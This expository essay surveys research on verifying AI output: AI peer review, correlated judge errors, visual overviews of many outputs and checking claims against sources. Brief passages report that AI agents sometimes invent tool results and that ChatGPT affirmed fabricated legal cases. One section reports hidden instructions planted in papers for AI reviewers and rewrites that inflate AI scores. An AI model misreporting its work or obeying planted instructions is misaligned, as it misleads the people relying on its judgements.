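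Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected. King and Worthington report that two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. They also cite a comparison of reviews for 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, where the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. Different models and measures of quality may explain much of this disagreement.

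### AI reviews at a large conference

The AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI reviews on live submissions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, using tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewer.

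The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67, for identifying technical errors. They did worse on the other three, with respondents finding them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and make unhelpful suggestions. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

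Among the committee members who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. This suggests that AI reviews are most useful alongside human ones, at least when the reviewers have time to read both. Many readers wanted shorter AI reviews, so an overloaded team would need to limit their length.

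### Raising a score without improving the paper

An author who knows that a model will judge a paper can write for the model. Baumann and colleagues gave a paper and its first AI review to a language model and asked it to rewrite the text. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45, although no person supervised the rewriting and the research stayed the same. Conferences generally allow authors to improve their writing with AI, so this needn't break any rule. Some scientists have gone further and hidden instructions to the AI reviewer in their papers, which most conferences forbid. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) brought the problem to a wider audience.

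Although no authors compete for the supplier team's attention, its sources have interests. A supplier in difficulty may publish a reassuring, well-written statement, and a judge influenced by style could rank it above a badly written local news item about unpaid workers. The analysts can test for this by having a model reword a few findings without changing the facts. If the scores change much, the judge is partly scoring the writing style.

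### Mistakes that both models make

A filter removes a false finding only if the judge detects the mistake. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 findings are false. A judge that catches 80% of them leaves 40. If a second judge also catches 80%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, eight remain.

Now suppose that half of the false findings come from a misunderstanding that the generator and both judges share. For example, all three models might read a supplier's decision to cancel its dividend as a failure to pay its debts. Each judge still catches 80% of the other 100 false findings, but only 10% of the ones that come from the shared misunderstanding. After the first judge, 20 + 90 = 110 false findings remain. After the second, 4 + 81 = 85 remain, more than ten times as many as if the models' mistakes were unrelated. Analysts may trust these 85 more than before because both judges approved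 them.

Models seem to resemble each other more than people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for one of each. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Their AI reviewers included GPT-5.1 and Claude, so using a judge from a different company probably reduces the problem without removing it.

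Two good reviewers may agree because they are both right, so agreement doesn't prove that they share mistakes. In the Nature study, 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. But if models raise the same points, they are also likely to miss the same points, and a third or fourth judge will add less than you would expect for its cost.

The people who build the filter can also cause the generator and the judge to make the same mistake. If one analyst writes both the generator's instructions and the judge's rubric, a poor definition of "supplier in trouble" will affect both models, even if they come from different companies. Asking a colleague to write the rubric is an easy precaution.

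### Can AI verify AI?

Whether AI can verify AI depends on what the second model does. A model that only reads findings and judges whether they sound right can help rank them, but it provides no independent evidence that any of them is true. If the model instead builds a file that crashes a program, the crash is just as good evidence as if a person had built the file. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's output as a hypothesis that a separate, predictable test must confirm.

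An agent can run a tool and then misread or invent its result, which makes an unverified claim look verified. Showing the analyst the tool's own output is therefore safer than showing the model's account of it. Few findings about suppliers have a test as decisive as a crash, but a judge can at least detect a misquotation, though only if it receives the original document along with the finding.

The better argument for human checking is that people make different mistakes from AI. The Nature study found that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticisms, but a panel of three AI reviewers raised only about half of a human panel's specific criticisms. Similarly, Stenberg considers human reviews of proposed code changes much better, yet in his experience AI tools often find another problem or two after people have finished. The usual argument, that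 people make fewer mistakes, has become weaker. King and Worthington's human experts made about three times as many incorrect claims as the model.

This gives the supplier team a reason to put some of the 67 hours that the filter saves into checking findings the models disagree about, and to have an analyst read some of the findings the models agree to discard.

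## Seeing a large set of outputs as a whole

The supplier team's analysts read the filter's ranked list of 232 findings from the top. That works well if they already know what matters, but they can notice some things only by looking at many findings together. Forty low-scoring findings about late deliveries might all involve the same port. The findings at positions 12 and 190 might contradict each other. A dozen suppliers might have no findings at all, and a single report of a factory fire might resemble nothing else in the set. An overview is a display of the whole set, including the 1,768 findings the filter discarded, that helps analysts notice such themes, disagreements, gaps and outliers.

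### Overview first, details later

The best-known rule for designing displays of large collections is "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996). A display that follows the rule lets people see the whole collection, zoom in on an interesting part, hide what doesn't matter and read individual items. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, had rediscovered the rule in ten projects.

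When teams use an AI filter, it usually removes most of the findings before anyone has seen the whole set, so nobody can notice a theme among those it removed.

Shneiderman also wanted people to be able to retrace their steps, which most prototypes of the time didn't allow. A record of those steps would help an analyst who later has to explain which parts of a set they looked at.

He considered the rule only a starting point and gave an example in which a map is the wrong tool. A foreigner who knows the name New Orleans, but not where the city is, may find it faster in an alphabetical list. Similarly, an analyst with a question about one named supplier should search for the name.

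### How to build a map of findings

The usual first step is to split the output into comparable pieces, such as findings that each make one claim. Reducing the pieces to a standard form also helps. *Ptolemy* (Wootton, Bromley and Setlur, 2026) describes a tool that maps the steps of a data analysis. The tool converts each step into a short description of its columns, filters and calculations, so two steps that do the same thing in different code appear in the same place on the map. The supplier team could reduce each finding to a supplier, an event and a date, as long as it also kept the original wording.

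A program then converts each piece into an embedding, the list of numbers that the team's filter already uses to detect near-duplicates. Each number is a coordinate, so a finding becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. Findings with similar meanings lie close together, but a single coordinate usually means nothing to a reader. In an invented example with three dimensions, a port strike might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), a dock closure (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a missed payment (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The cosine similarity is 0.99 between the strike and the closure, and 0.27 between the strike and the payment.

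Next, the program groups the points. In a common method called k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Another method, HDBSCAN, groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points ungrouped, without the user having to choose the number of groups.

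People can't view a space with hundreds of dimensions, so another program projects the points onto two. Two popular programs for this, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point's closest neighbours close, but they preserve longer distances less well. A language model then reads some or all of the items in each group and writes a label. Each dot on the map needs a link to the full finding and its source, because otherwise the analyst sees only the label.

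A map like this doesn't automatically show gaps, because a supplier with no findings has no dot. Ptolemy addresses this by generating a range of possible analyses before the user starts, so the user can see which areas they haven't explored. The user can also click on an empty area and ask for an analysis that would belong there. The supplier team could do something simpler and list all its suppliers in a table with the number of findings for each, including zeros.

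Wootton and colleagues compared their map with a free-form canvas and a tree. The map made it easier for people to orient themselves and compare similar analyses, but ordered layouts made it easier to decide what to do next. An analyst might use a map to understand the week's findings, then go back to a list to work through them.

### Comparing the text itself

Some researchers prefer to keep all the text on the screen and make it easier to compare. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, made an early case for inspecting tens to hundreds of outputs together, a range they call the mesoscale. They interviewed eight people who worked with language models, and all of them read outputs themselves because they couldn't answer their questions with automatic scores. One start-up founder had printed out a thousand outputs and read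 them all.

Their interface places outputs side by side in a grid and highlights exact matches or unusual words. Its most popular feature gives the same colour to sentences that use similar words and appear at similar points in different outputs. Readers can then skip sentences that repeat ones they have already read, and an uncoloured sentence is probably unique.

In an experiment, 24 graduate students used both this interface and a plain list. When they had to choose and edit one of nine rewritten emails, the interface made no measurable difference, probably because nine emails are easy to read. When they compared 25 answers from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they listed significantly more differences with the interface. They also spent about a minute longer, so extra effort may explain part of the gain. The researchers counted the differences without checking whether they were real.

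In eight case studies, other people tried the interface on their own work. One participant, who was developing a prompt for journalists, found one failure in 50 outputs that would have broken the web application she was planning. If the true failure rate is 2%, someone who reads ten outputs has an 82% chance of seeing no failures (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Another participant, working on trademark law, couldn't imagine reading more than 20 outputs at once. She also needed to see sentences in context, but one of the views removed that context.

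### GROVE and its three experiments

GROVE, presented in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), condenses the text further. It turns each output into a chain of words and merges words that match or have similar meanings, unless they occur at very different points in the text. This produces a graph in which each output is a path from left to right. The paths join where outputs are alike and split where they differ. A list linked to the graph contains the original texts.

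For example, a model asked to invent a historical figure produced biographies that mostly followed the same sentence pattern, and most of the characters were named Elara. A user who asks once would see a single reasonable biography and have no reason to suspect the repetition.

Reif and colleagues tested the graph against a plain scrolling list in three online experiments. In one, participants judged which of two sets of outputs was more varied. The sets came from the same prompt at slightly different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), and the researchers treated the higher-temperature set as the more varied one. In the other two, participants answered detailed questions about one or two sets of 20 outputs, such as which name appeared most often or which prompt had produced a given sentence.

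| Task | People recruited | People analysed | Accuracy with the graph, compared with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which set is more varied | 47 | 36 | 12 percentage points higher |
| Answering questions about one set | 44 | 26 | 5.7 points lower |
| Answering questions about two sets | 40 | 40 | 10 points lower |

All three differences are statistically significant. The result for one set is the weakest, because 18 of the 44 people ran out of time with one of the displays and were left out. The participants role-played as game designers and read short descriptions of monsters and places, which is different from an analyst's work.

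In all three experiments, participants thought the graph helped them better understand the range of outputs, even though they answered the detailed questions less accurately with it. Analysts' preference for a display is therefore not enough reason for a team to choose it.

The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure, such as different translations of the same line. Longer and more varied texts tangle the graph, and adding more outputs makes the tangle worse. A graph of stories about Seattle was unreadable, so this design would be a poor choice for reading the long records of an AI agent's work. About 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the graph with a list, but Reif and colleagues didn't test the combination.

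### Evalet: mapping fragments

A long output can be good in one paragraph and bad in the next, so a single dot on a map may represent it poorly. *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool that helps people check a model judge, maps fragments instead. For each criterion, the judge picks out the relevant fragments, briefly describes what each one does and rates it as positive or negative.

Evalet embeds these descriptions rather than the original words. In an explanation of the immune system for a young child, one fragment has T cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" and another compares them to tanks. The two share few words, but both use images of war, so they can end up in the same group. The tool uses HDBSCAN to make small groups and k-means to combine them into larger ones. Embeddings sometimes separate similar ideas or combine different ones, so a language model then moves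 small groups that seem misplaced.

Ten people with experience of language models used both Evalet, which splits outputs into fragments, and a version that scored whole outputs, with 100 horror stories or advertisements in each. They found 48% more problems with the judge's ratings when they had fragments, an average of 3.4 compared with 2.3. Both versions included a map, so the study supports splitting outputs more than it supports mapping them.

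Fragments did not help people find more problems in the stories and advertisements themselves. People found an average of 2.7 problems with fragments and 3.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. With fragments, people felt more confident that they could fix the problems they had found. But some lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as a story's structure, and had to go back to the complete texts.

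In a separate test, the judge found about 90% of the sentences that people had marked as having errors. The other 10% won't appear on the map, so a user can find them only by reading the outputs. People had not marked about 40% of the sentences that the judge flagged. The judge can also misread a fragment without its context. For example, a model gave a harmless answer when asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, but the judge flagged several sentences in the answer as harmful.

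### VisPile: sorting documents into piles

VisPile, Coscia and Endert's tool for intelligence analysts, is closer to the supplier team's work. Analysts search a collection by keyword, topic or meaning and drag documents into piles. They can then ask a model to summarise a pile, extract names from it or suggest questions.

Six professional analysts each spent an hour with 845 fictional news reports about a disappearance on an island. They all started with large piles of reports and split the piles as they learned more, much as Shneiderman recommends. They could compare groups of documents quickly and follow several explanations at once, and one was glad not to have to read 200 documents.

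However, the analysts couldn't rely on the model's answers. It invented a meaning for an acronym, gave one analyst inconsistent answers and missed a fact that a second analyst knew was in the collection. The second analyst couldn't tell whether the documents lacked the information or the model had failed to find it, but eventually found the answer with a button that adds related documents to a pile. Three analysts also used a feature that links each sentence of an answer to the most similar sentence in the documents.

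The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so these errors are probably less common now. Still, an analyst with a newer model has the same difficulty whenever an answer leaves something out. The study didn't compare the tool with another one or measure whether the analysts reached better conclusions.

### Four ways an overview can mislead

**Distorted distances.** Two groups may look far apart on a flat map even when their contents are fairly similar. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between groups even when the map doesn't preserve them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE picture with clear groups could have come from data in which the groups are barely separate.

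A project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans published a UMAP plot coloured by the volunteers' self-reported race. The plot appeared to show distinct groups, and critics objected that it falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

The picture can also change by chance. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. For one dataset, the number of visible groups varied between runs. Another dataset was a random cloud with no groups, and its picture was almost the same every time but had dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise. An analyst should therefore repeat the projection both unchanged and with a little noise added or some of the findings left out, and trust only the groups that remain. To check whether two findings are really similar, a program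 should compare their original embeddings, as Ptolemy does.

**Rare items in large groups.** A finding can get lost in a large group even when it's very different from the rest. K-means is designed to minimise the sum of the squared distances between points and the centres of their groups. Suppose 300 reports about changes of address are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and one report of a factory fire is at 30. If the user asks for two groups, putting the fire in its own group gives a total of about 2,500. Splitting the address reports in half and adding the fire to the nearer half gives only about 1,130. The second grouping is therefore better by k-means' measure, although it hides the one important report among unimportant ones.

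The remedy is to list and read the members of each group that are farthest from its centre. In this example, the fire is about eight times as far from the centre as any of the address reports in its group. With HDBSCAN, the analyst should also read the ungrouped findings, since a factory fire may well be one of them. GROVE has a slider that simplifies the graph by fading rare words. This is useful for seeing the main themes, but the slider should be off when someone is looking for exceptions.

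A label written by a model can be wrong or fit only some of the group. In *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini described groups that a user selected on a map. One group, in data on 333 penguins, contained several species. The model's descriptions mentioned "broad variability" or something similarly vague, but never identified the mix of species. In data from a bank's marketing campaign, descriptions based on a 20% sample missed the link between housing loans and customers' decisions. They were also vaguer and sometimes wrong. Descriptions based on averages and counts calculated by a program were the most reliable.

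These were tables of data, and a model may do better with text. But Buchmüller and colleagues warn of "misleading fluency", in which persuasive wording hides a factual error, and any label can have this problem. The team can have a program count the suppliers, dates and sources in each group and give the model those figures. An analyst can also mix ten findings from a group with ten from its neighbours, hide where they came from and ask a colleague which ones fit the label. If the colleague can't tell the two sets apart, the label needs rewriting.

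**Similar outputs can be mistaken for agreement.** A dense group may come from a single source, like the six findings about one port strike, or from a tendency of the model. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, it kept answering Zeus, even at high temperatures. Twenty such answers show what the model tends to give, but they are no better as evidence than one.

Repeated findings can add little information when their errors are correlated. If n estimates are equally reliable and every pair of their errors has a correlation of ρ, a standard statistical formula shows that averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty estimates are worth fewer than two independent ones. The true correlation is rarely known, so the practical check is to count the original sources in each group. Five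 newspapers that reprinted the same agency report should count as one source. A program can then draw each group at a size proportional to its number of sources rather than its number of findings.

### Which view suits which question

None of these studies measured whether a team with an overview wrote better briefings, so the advice in the table is provisional. A team with only a few dozen findings can probably read them all without a map.

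| Question | Suitable view |
|---|---|
| What are most of the findings about? | A map or list of groups, with links to the full text |
| How varied are a model's short answers to one prompt? | A graph like GROVE's |
| How do two models or prompts differ in detail? | The texts side by side, with similar sentences highlighted |
| How often does a particular name appear? | A plain list with a search or count function |
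| Does a model judge treat similar passages alike? | A map of fragments, coloured by rating |
| Which suppliers have no findings? | A table of all suppliers, including zeros |
| What is unusual this week? | A list of ungrouped findings and those farthest from their group's centre |
| Which findings should we check next? | A ranked list |

An overview can show an analyst where to look, but the analyst needs other methods to establish whether a particular finding is true. These include visual aids for checking a single answer.

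The supplier team has 67 hours a week left after checking the findings that its filter keeps. It could sort all 2,000 findings into about thirty groups and read ten from each, five at random and the five farthest from the group's centre. Deciding whether a finding deserves a full check takes two minutes, so this would take ten hours. If the analysts find something important in a group that the filter almost always discards, they should read the rest of the group and probably change the filter.

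## Checking claims against sources, calculations and proofs

A finding is harder to verify when it contains several claims that need different checks. Suppose the supplier team receives a finding with three claims about a fictional foundry, Borek Castings: its late deliveries rose by 40% in the third quarter, a regional newspaper reported a missed debt payment in September, and Borek will probably stop deliveries before the end of the year.

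### One claim at a time

The analyst should split the finding into separate claims and classify each one. For each claim, the analyst then chooses the easiest check that doesn't depend on the model's own text, and records the result.

| Claim | Kind | Cheapest independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries rose by 40% | Calculation | Recount them in the delivery records | Correct, from 10 to 14 |
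| A newspaper reported a missed payment | Quotation | Open the article | Correct |
| Borek missed the payment | Fact | Ask Borek, or look for an official filing | Not confirmed |
| Borek will probably stop deliveries | Judgement | Weigh the reasons for and against | Open |

Opening the article confirms only what the newspaper printed, and the newspaper may be wrong. The record should distinguish "not confirmed" from "false". It should also name the evidence, the analyst and the date, so that a colleague who later hears from Borek's bank can update one line without repeating the other checks.

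Asking the same model whether it was right is not an independent check. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a court document that cited invented cases. When asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that they were and that reputable legal databases contained them. The judge fined the lawyer, who could have checked the cases in a few minutes by searching one of those databases.

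Gordon and colleagues call it co-audit when a tool helps a person double-check AI output, whether or not the tool itself uses AI. Their advice came from a one-day workshop at Microsoft, so most of it rests on experience and examples rather than experiments.

A check can also reveal a mistake in the request. The analyst might realise, for example, that the factory keeps a week's stock of Borek's parts, so only deliveries more than a week late cause trouble. The count of 14 would then be correct but of little use, and the analyst should change the question before asking the model again.

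### Matching answers to their sources

If a finding quotes a document word for word, a program can search the document for the quotation almost instantly. But models often change the wording slightly, so the program also has to recognise close matches.

SCILIRE, a system that turns scientific papers into tables of data, compares every cell of a table with the text of the source paper. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built it. SCILIRE uses fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are, and displays the strength of each match so that users can start with the cells that match worst. Users can also ask for the three most relevant paragraphs of the paper, with the matching words in bold.

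This is a provenance check, which tests whether a statement came from the source the system cites. A strong match shows that the words are in the document, but they may refer to something else. For example, "14 late deliveries" would match perfectly even if the source's sentence were about another foundry. A correct paraphrase, however, may match badly. Match strength therefore helps reviewers decide where to look first, but it is a poor reason to accept a claim unread.

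Four groups of scientists used SCILIRE for their own projects. In the first round of checking, they changed between 7% and 35% of the values. SCILIRE included their corrected records as examples in later prompts. By the last trial round, the share of values changed in an environmental project had fallen from 35% to 3%, and the time per paper had fallen from 13 minutes to three. Results elsewhere were less consistent. In an agricultural project, the share of changed values fell from 30% to 20% but the time per paper rose by a minute, and in a medical project both figures rose.

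These figures come from small samples, the 15 to 42 papers per project that the scientists checked in the trial rounds. Corrections can also fall because people have begun to check less carefully.

Some of the scientists checked by going straight to the original paper, while others preferred the three paragraphs. Bölücü and colleagues took this as a reason to offer both, but these preferences don't show which is better for finding errors.

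### Documents, passages or explanations?

A second CSIRO study tested this directly. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public in the United States to each judge 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place, what it found and what its authors recommended. A model wrote all the answers, and the researchers had told it to make some plausible but wrong. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

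The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 54. The first group could read and search the full article as a PDF. The second saw three paragraphs chosen by BM25, a standard search method that ranks text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
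|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The times are for correct judgements only. The last two rows are calculated from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Of every 100 answers in the explanation group, 30 would then be wrong. If participants caught c of these, they accepted the other 30 − c. They accepted 86.5 answers in total, so 56.5 + c of those were correct. Adding the c wrong answers they caught gives 56.5 + 2c correct judgements. This equals 80.8, so c is about 12, or 41% of the 30 wrong answers.

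Participants with explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either other group. They accepted almost every answer, which was the right decision for the 70% that were correct and the wrong one for the rest. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, because the differences between the three groups could be due to chance. On that measure alone, explanations might seem the best choice, since they save the most time.

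Compared with passages, explanations would save about 13 minutes per 100 answers but let through 12 more errors, roughly one for each minute saved. However, people who used passages wrongly rejected about 11 of the 70 correct answers, compared with one for people who used explanations. In most analytic work, wrongly rejecting a finding that somebody can look at again does less harm than including a false one in the briefing.

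### Why explanations made errors harder to catch

Irons and colleagues draw on earlier research on automation, which separates finding information from making a decision. Help with finding information usually improves people's work. But when a system also recommends a decision, people tend to engage less with the task and know less about its context, so they are worse at noticing the system's mistakes. Participants had to decide for themselves when they read the passages, whereas the explanations came with a verdict.

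Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. Confidence was about the same in all three groups, and the group given explanations trusted them no more than the others trusted the article or the passages. But that group trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the group with the full article and 4.3 for the group with passages. The researchers suggest that people who accept more answers may infer that the AI is accurate, and then check its next answers less critically.

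The researchers excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the evidence, so ignoring it doesn't explain the result. But the design may exaggerate the danger of explanations. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had reason to expect a neutral opinion but often read an argument for one side. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped them more.

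The participants were also paid members of the public with no stake in the data, so specialists might be more critical. Still, many products show a fluent justification next to each answer, and a tired analyst may not be much more critical than the participants were.

### When three passages are not enough

For simple answers, such as a location or the name of a technology, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of evidence. For answers that summarised or listed several things, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs a further test.

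One plausible reason passages fail on complex answers is that the search method looked for paragraphs that resembled the answer, and a paragraph that contradicts the answer or adds to it may use quite different words. Suppose a model reports that a supplier blames its delays on a strike and a steel shortage, but the last page of the supplier's letter also mentions a fire. The three best-matching paragraphs would probably be about the strike and the steel. They would support every claim in the answer, and a reader who saw only those paragraphs would not know that the answer had left out the fire.

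When the passages didn't show whether an answer was correct, participants seem to have preferred to reject it. This may explain why they accepted fewer than 70% of the answers, even though 70% were correct.

The supplier team could show analysts the passages first and keep the full document one click away. An analyst should open the document whenever a claim summarises it, lists several items or states that something is absent, since no passage can prove an absence. If the team also wants a model's opinion, analysts could record their own judgement before seeing it. Irons and colleagues also mention explanations that give the case for and against an answer. These have shown promise in other studies but may not fully solve the problem.

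### Calculations and code

Recounting Borek's late deliveries confirms that they rose from 10 to 14, or by 40%. But if Borek's total deliveries rose from 100 to 140 over the same period, 10% arrived late in both quarters. The 40% figure would then be correct but would give readers the wrong impression that Borek had become less reliable. An analyst has to check both what the model did and whether the data support the conclusion its output suggests.

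*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports that analysts already move between these two questions. The researchers gave 22 people with data analysis experience a set of analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, most of which contained a real error. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the data at every stage of the calculation.

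In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by examining the procedure the AI had followed. They noticed a possible problem on 31 occasions, and on 17 of these they went on to examine the data. For example, a participant checking a list of the five best-rated Nivea products noticed that the AI had ignored the brand "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table to see which products were missing.

Analysts could spot some errors without reading code. One participant saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another planned to add up a column of percentages to see whether they totaled 100. Gu and colleagues recommend such quick checks, which work best when analysts already have an idea of what the answer should look like.

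An analyst's idea of the expected answer has to come from somewhere other than the AI. In one task, the AI had to find how many items bought in November had been returned. The question meant the number of different products, but the AI counted every unit. One participant looked at the data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what to expect, and found that the result matched because both contained the same mistake. An analyst can avoid this by writing down a rough expected answer before reading how the AI got its own.

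The study describes how people check but doesn't establish which order of checks catches the most errors. The participants worked with unfamiliar data and couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions. They also knew they were looking for mistakes, so people may look less hard in ordinary work.

Charts can contain the same kind of hard-to-see mistake. Inala, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI*, note that people have trouble telling apart charts that all look correct but rest on different analyses, especially if they can't see where the numbers came from. Their example is a chart of renewable electricity in the five countries with the highest carbon dioxide emissions. Their data have no 2020 emissions figure for the United States, so a program that ranked countries by their emissions that year might leave it out and still produce a chart that looked just as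 finished.

Several co-audit tools help people who don't read code. One translates a model's program into numbered steps in plain language. If a user asks for average monthly sales, the steps might be to create a new column and fill it with sales divided by 12. A user whose data cover only nine months can see that this is wrong and edit the step.

Another tool, ColDeco, works inside a spreadsheet. It splits a complicated calculation into extra columns, each with a short description, and groups the rows by how the calculation behaved. In one example, a program was meant to build initials from people's first, middle and last names. ColDeco separated the rows that had initials from those where the program had wrongly returned nothing, so the user could go straight to the faulty rows without scrolling through the whole table.

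### Making errors visible

A chart of Borek's late deliveries next to its total deliveries would have revealed the problem with the 40% at a glance. *Validatory Visualization for Human-GenAI Co-Creation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term validatory visualisation for displays meant to help someone decide whether to accept a machine's output. These displays give an overview of the output and show evidence about it, such as where it came from and how uncertain it is. A familiar example is a programming tool that colours the lines an AI has changed.

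Colour can also direct attention to likely errors. Gordon and colleagues describe an experimental search tool that highlighted numbers according to the probabilities the underlying model had assigned to its own words. Overall, the highlighting helped people spot incorrect information faster. However, a model can assign a high probability to a wrong number, so an analyst shouldn't assume that high-probability numbers are correct.

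Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to compare the value of a better display with that of a better AI. Let L be the time for one round of asking, waiting and checking. Let p be the probability that a round ends with usable output, including output that the user repairs. Let q be the probability that the user repairs it, and R the time a repair takes. The user needs 1 ÷ p rounds on average, so the expected time is

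(L + q × R) ÷ p.

Suppose an analyst wants a table that would take an hour to make by hand. Asking and waiting take three minutes and checking takes 12, so L is 15. Out of ten attempts, six produce a usable table, two produce one that needs a 20-minute repair, and two fail, so the analyst asks again. The expected time is (15 + 0.2 × 20) ÷ 0.8, or just under 24 minutes. A perfect AI would reduce it to 15 minutes, because the analyst would still have to ask, wait and check. Keeping the original AI but using a display that halves the checking time would reduce it to (9 + 4) ÷ 0.8, or about 16 minutes. In this example, the better display saves almost as much time as a perfect AI would.

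The AI saves time only if checking the output is quicker than doing the work by hand. Checking is often quicker, but Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample from computer science. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, even though anyone can write one that does. Similarly, a model can write in a second that none of the team's suppliers is in dispute with its bank, but an analyst could spend weeks trying to confirm it.

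The formula also has no term for errors that the user misses. Under it, the explanations in the CSIRO study would rank as the best kind of evidence because people judged them fastest. A team that compares displays should therefore plant known errors in the output and measure both how many of them people catch and how long people take.

### Judgements

Nobody can look up whether Borek will stop deliveries, but the analyst can check the claims behind the prediction that it probably will, and ask what else might explain them. Here, the missed payment is unconfirmed and the share of late deliveries hasn't changed. The two correct claims in the table therefore give little support to the prediction, and the analyst has good reason to leave it out of the briefing or present it as a possibility to watch.

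If the evidence were stronger, the analyst could replace "probably" with a rough probability, such as 60%, and write down what would change it. A new loan might lower the figure, and a second missed payment would raise it. The team can later compare the estimates with what happened. One wrong estimate proves little, but if only a quarter of the events rated at 60% happen, the analysts are too pessimistic about suppliers.

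Gordon and colleagues suggest involving a second person in a check. This is especially useful for judgements, because a colleague may know something that isn't in the documents, for example that Borek is always late in August.

Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who hasn't explored a dataset may be unable to tell which facts in it are valuable. This weakens the assumption that anyone who could have done a task can check an AI's version of it. An analyst who has read a few years of Borek's letters will judge the prediction better than one who has seen only the finding, so it may be worth reading some sources in full even when no particular claim requires it.

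### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking is easiest in formal mathematics, where a program can determine whether a proof is valid, however long it is. Mathematicians write the proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check, such as Lean. Lean's kernel, the program that does the checking, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before it.

The largest example so far concerns finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem that classifies them has perhaps the longest proof people have ever written, at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. As recently as 2024, a Lean user in an online discussion with Carneiro (2024) thought the proof was so long that getting people to translate it would be hopeless, but suggested it as a challenge for AI.

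In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete formalization of the Enormous Theorem in Lean. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and that the result has about 43.1 million lines. Reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than sixteen months. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean's kernel checks every step in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and regardless of how convincing it sounds.

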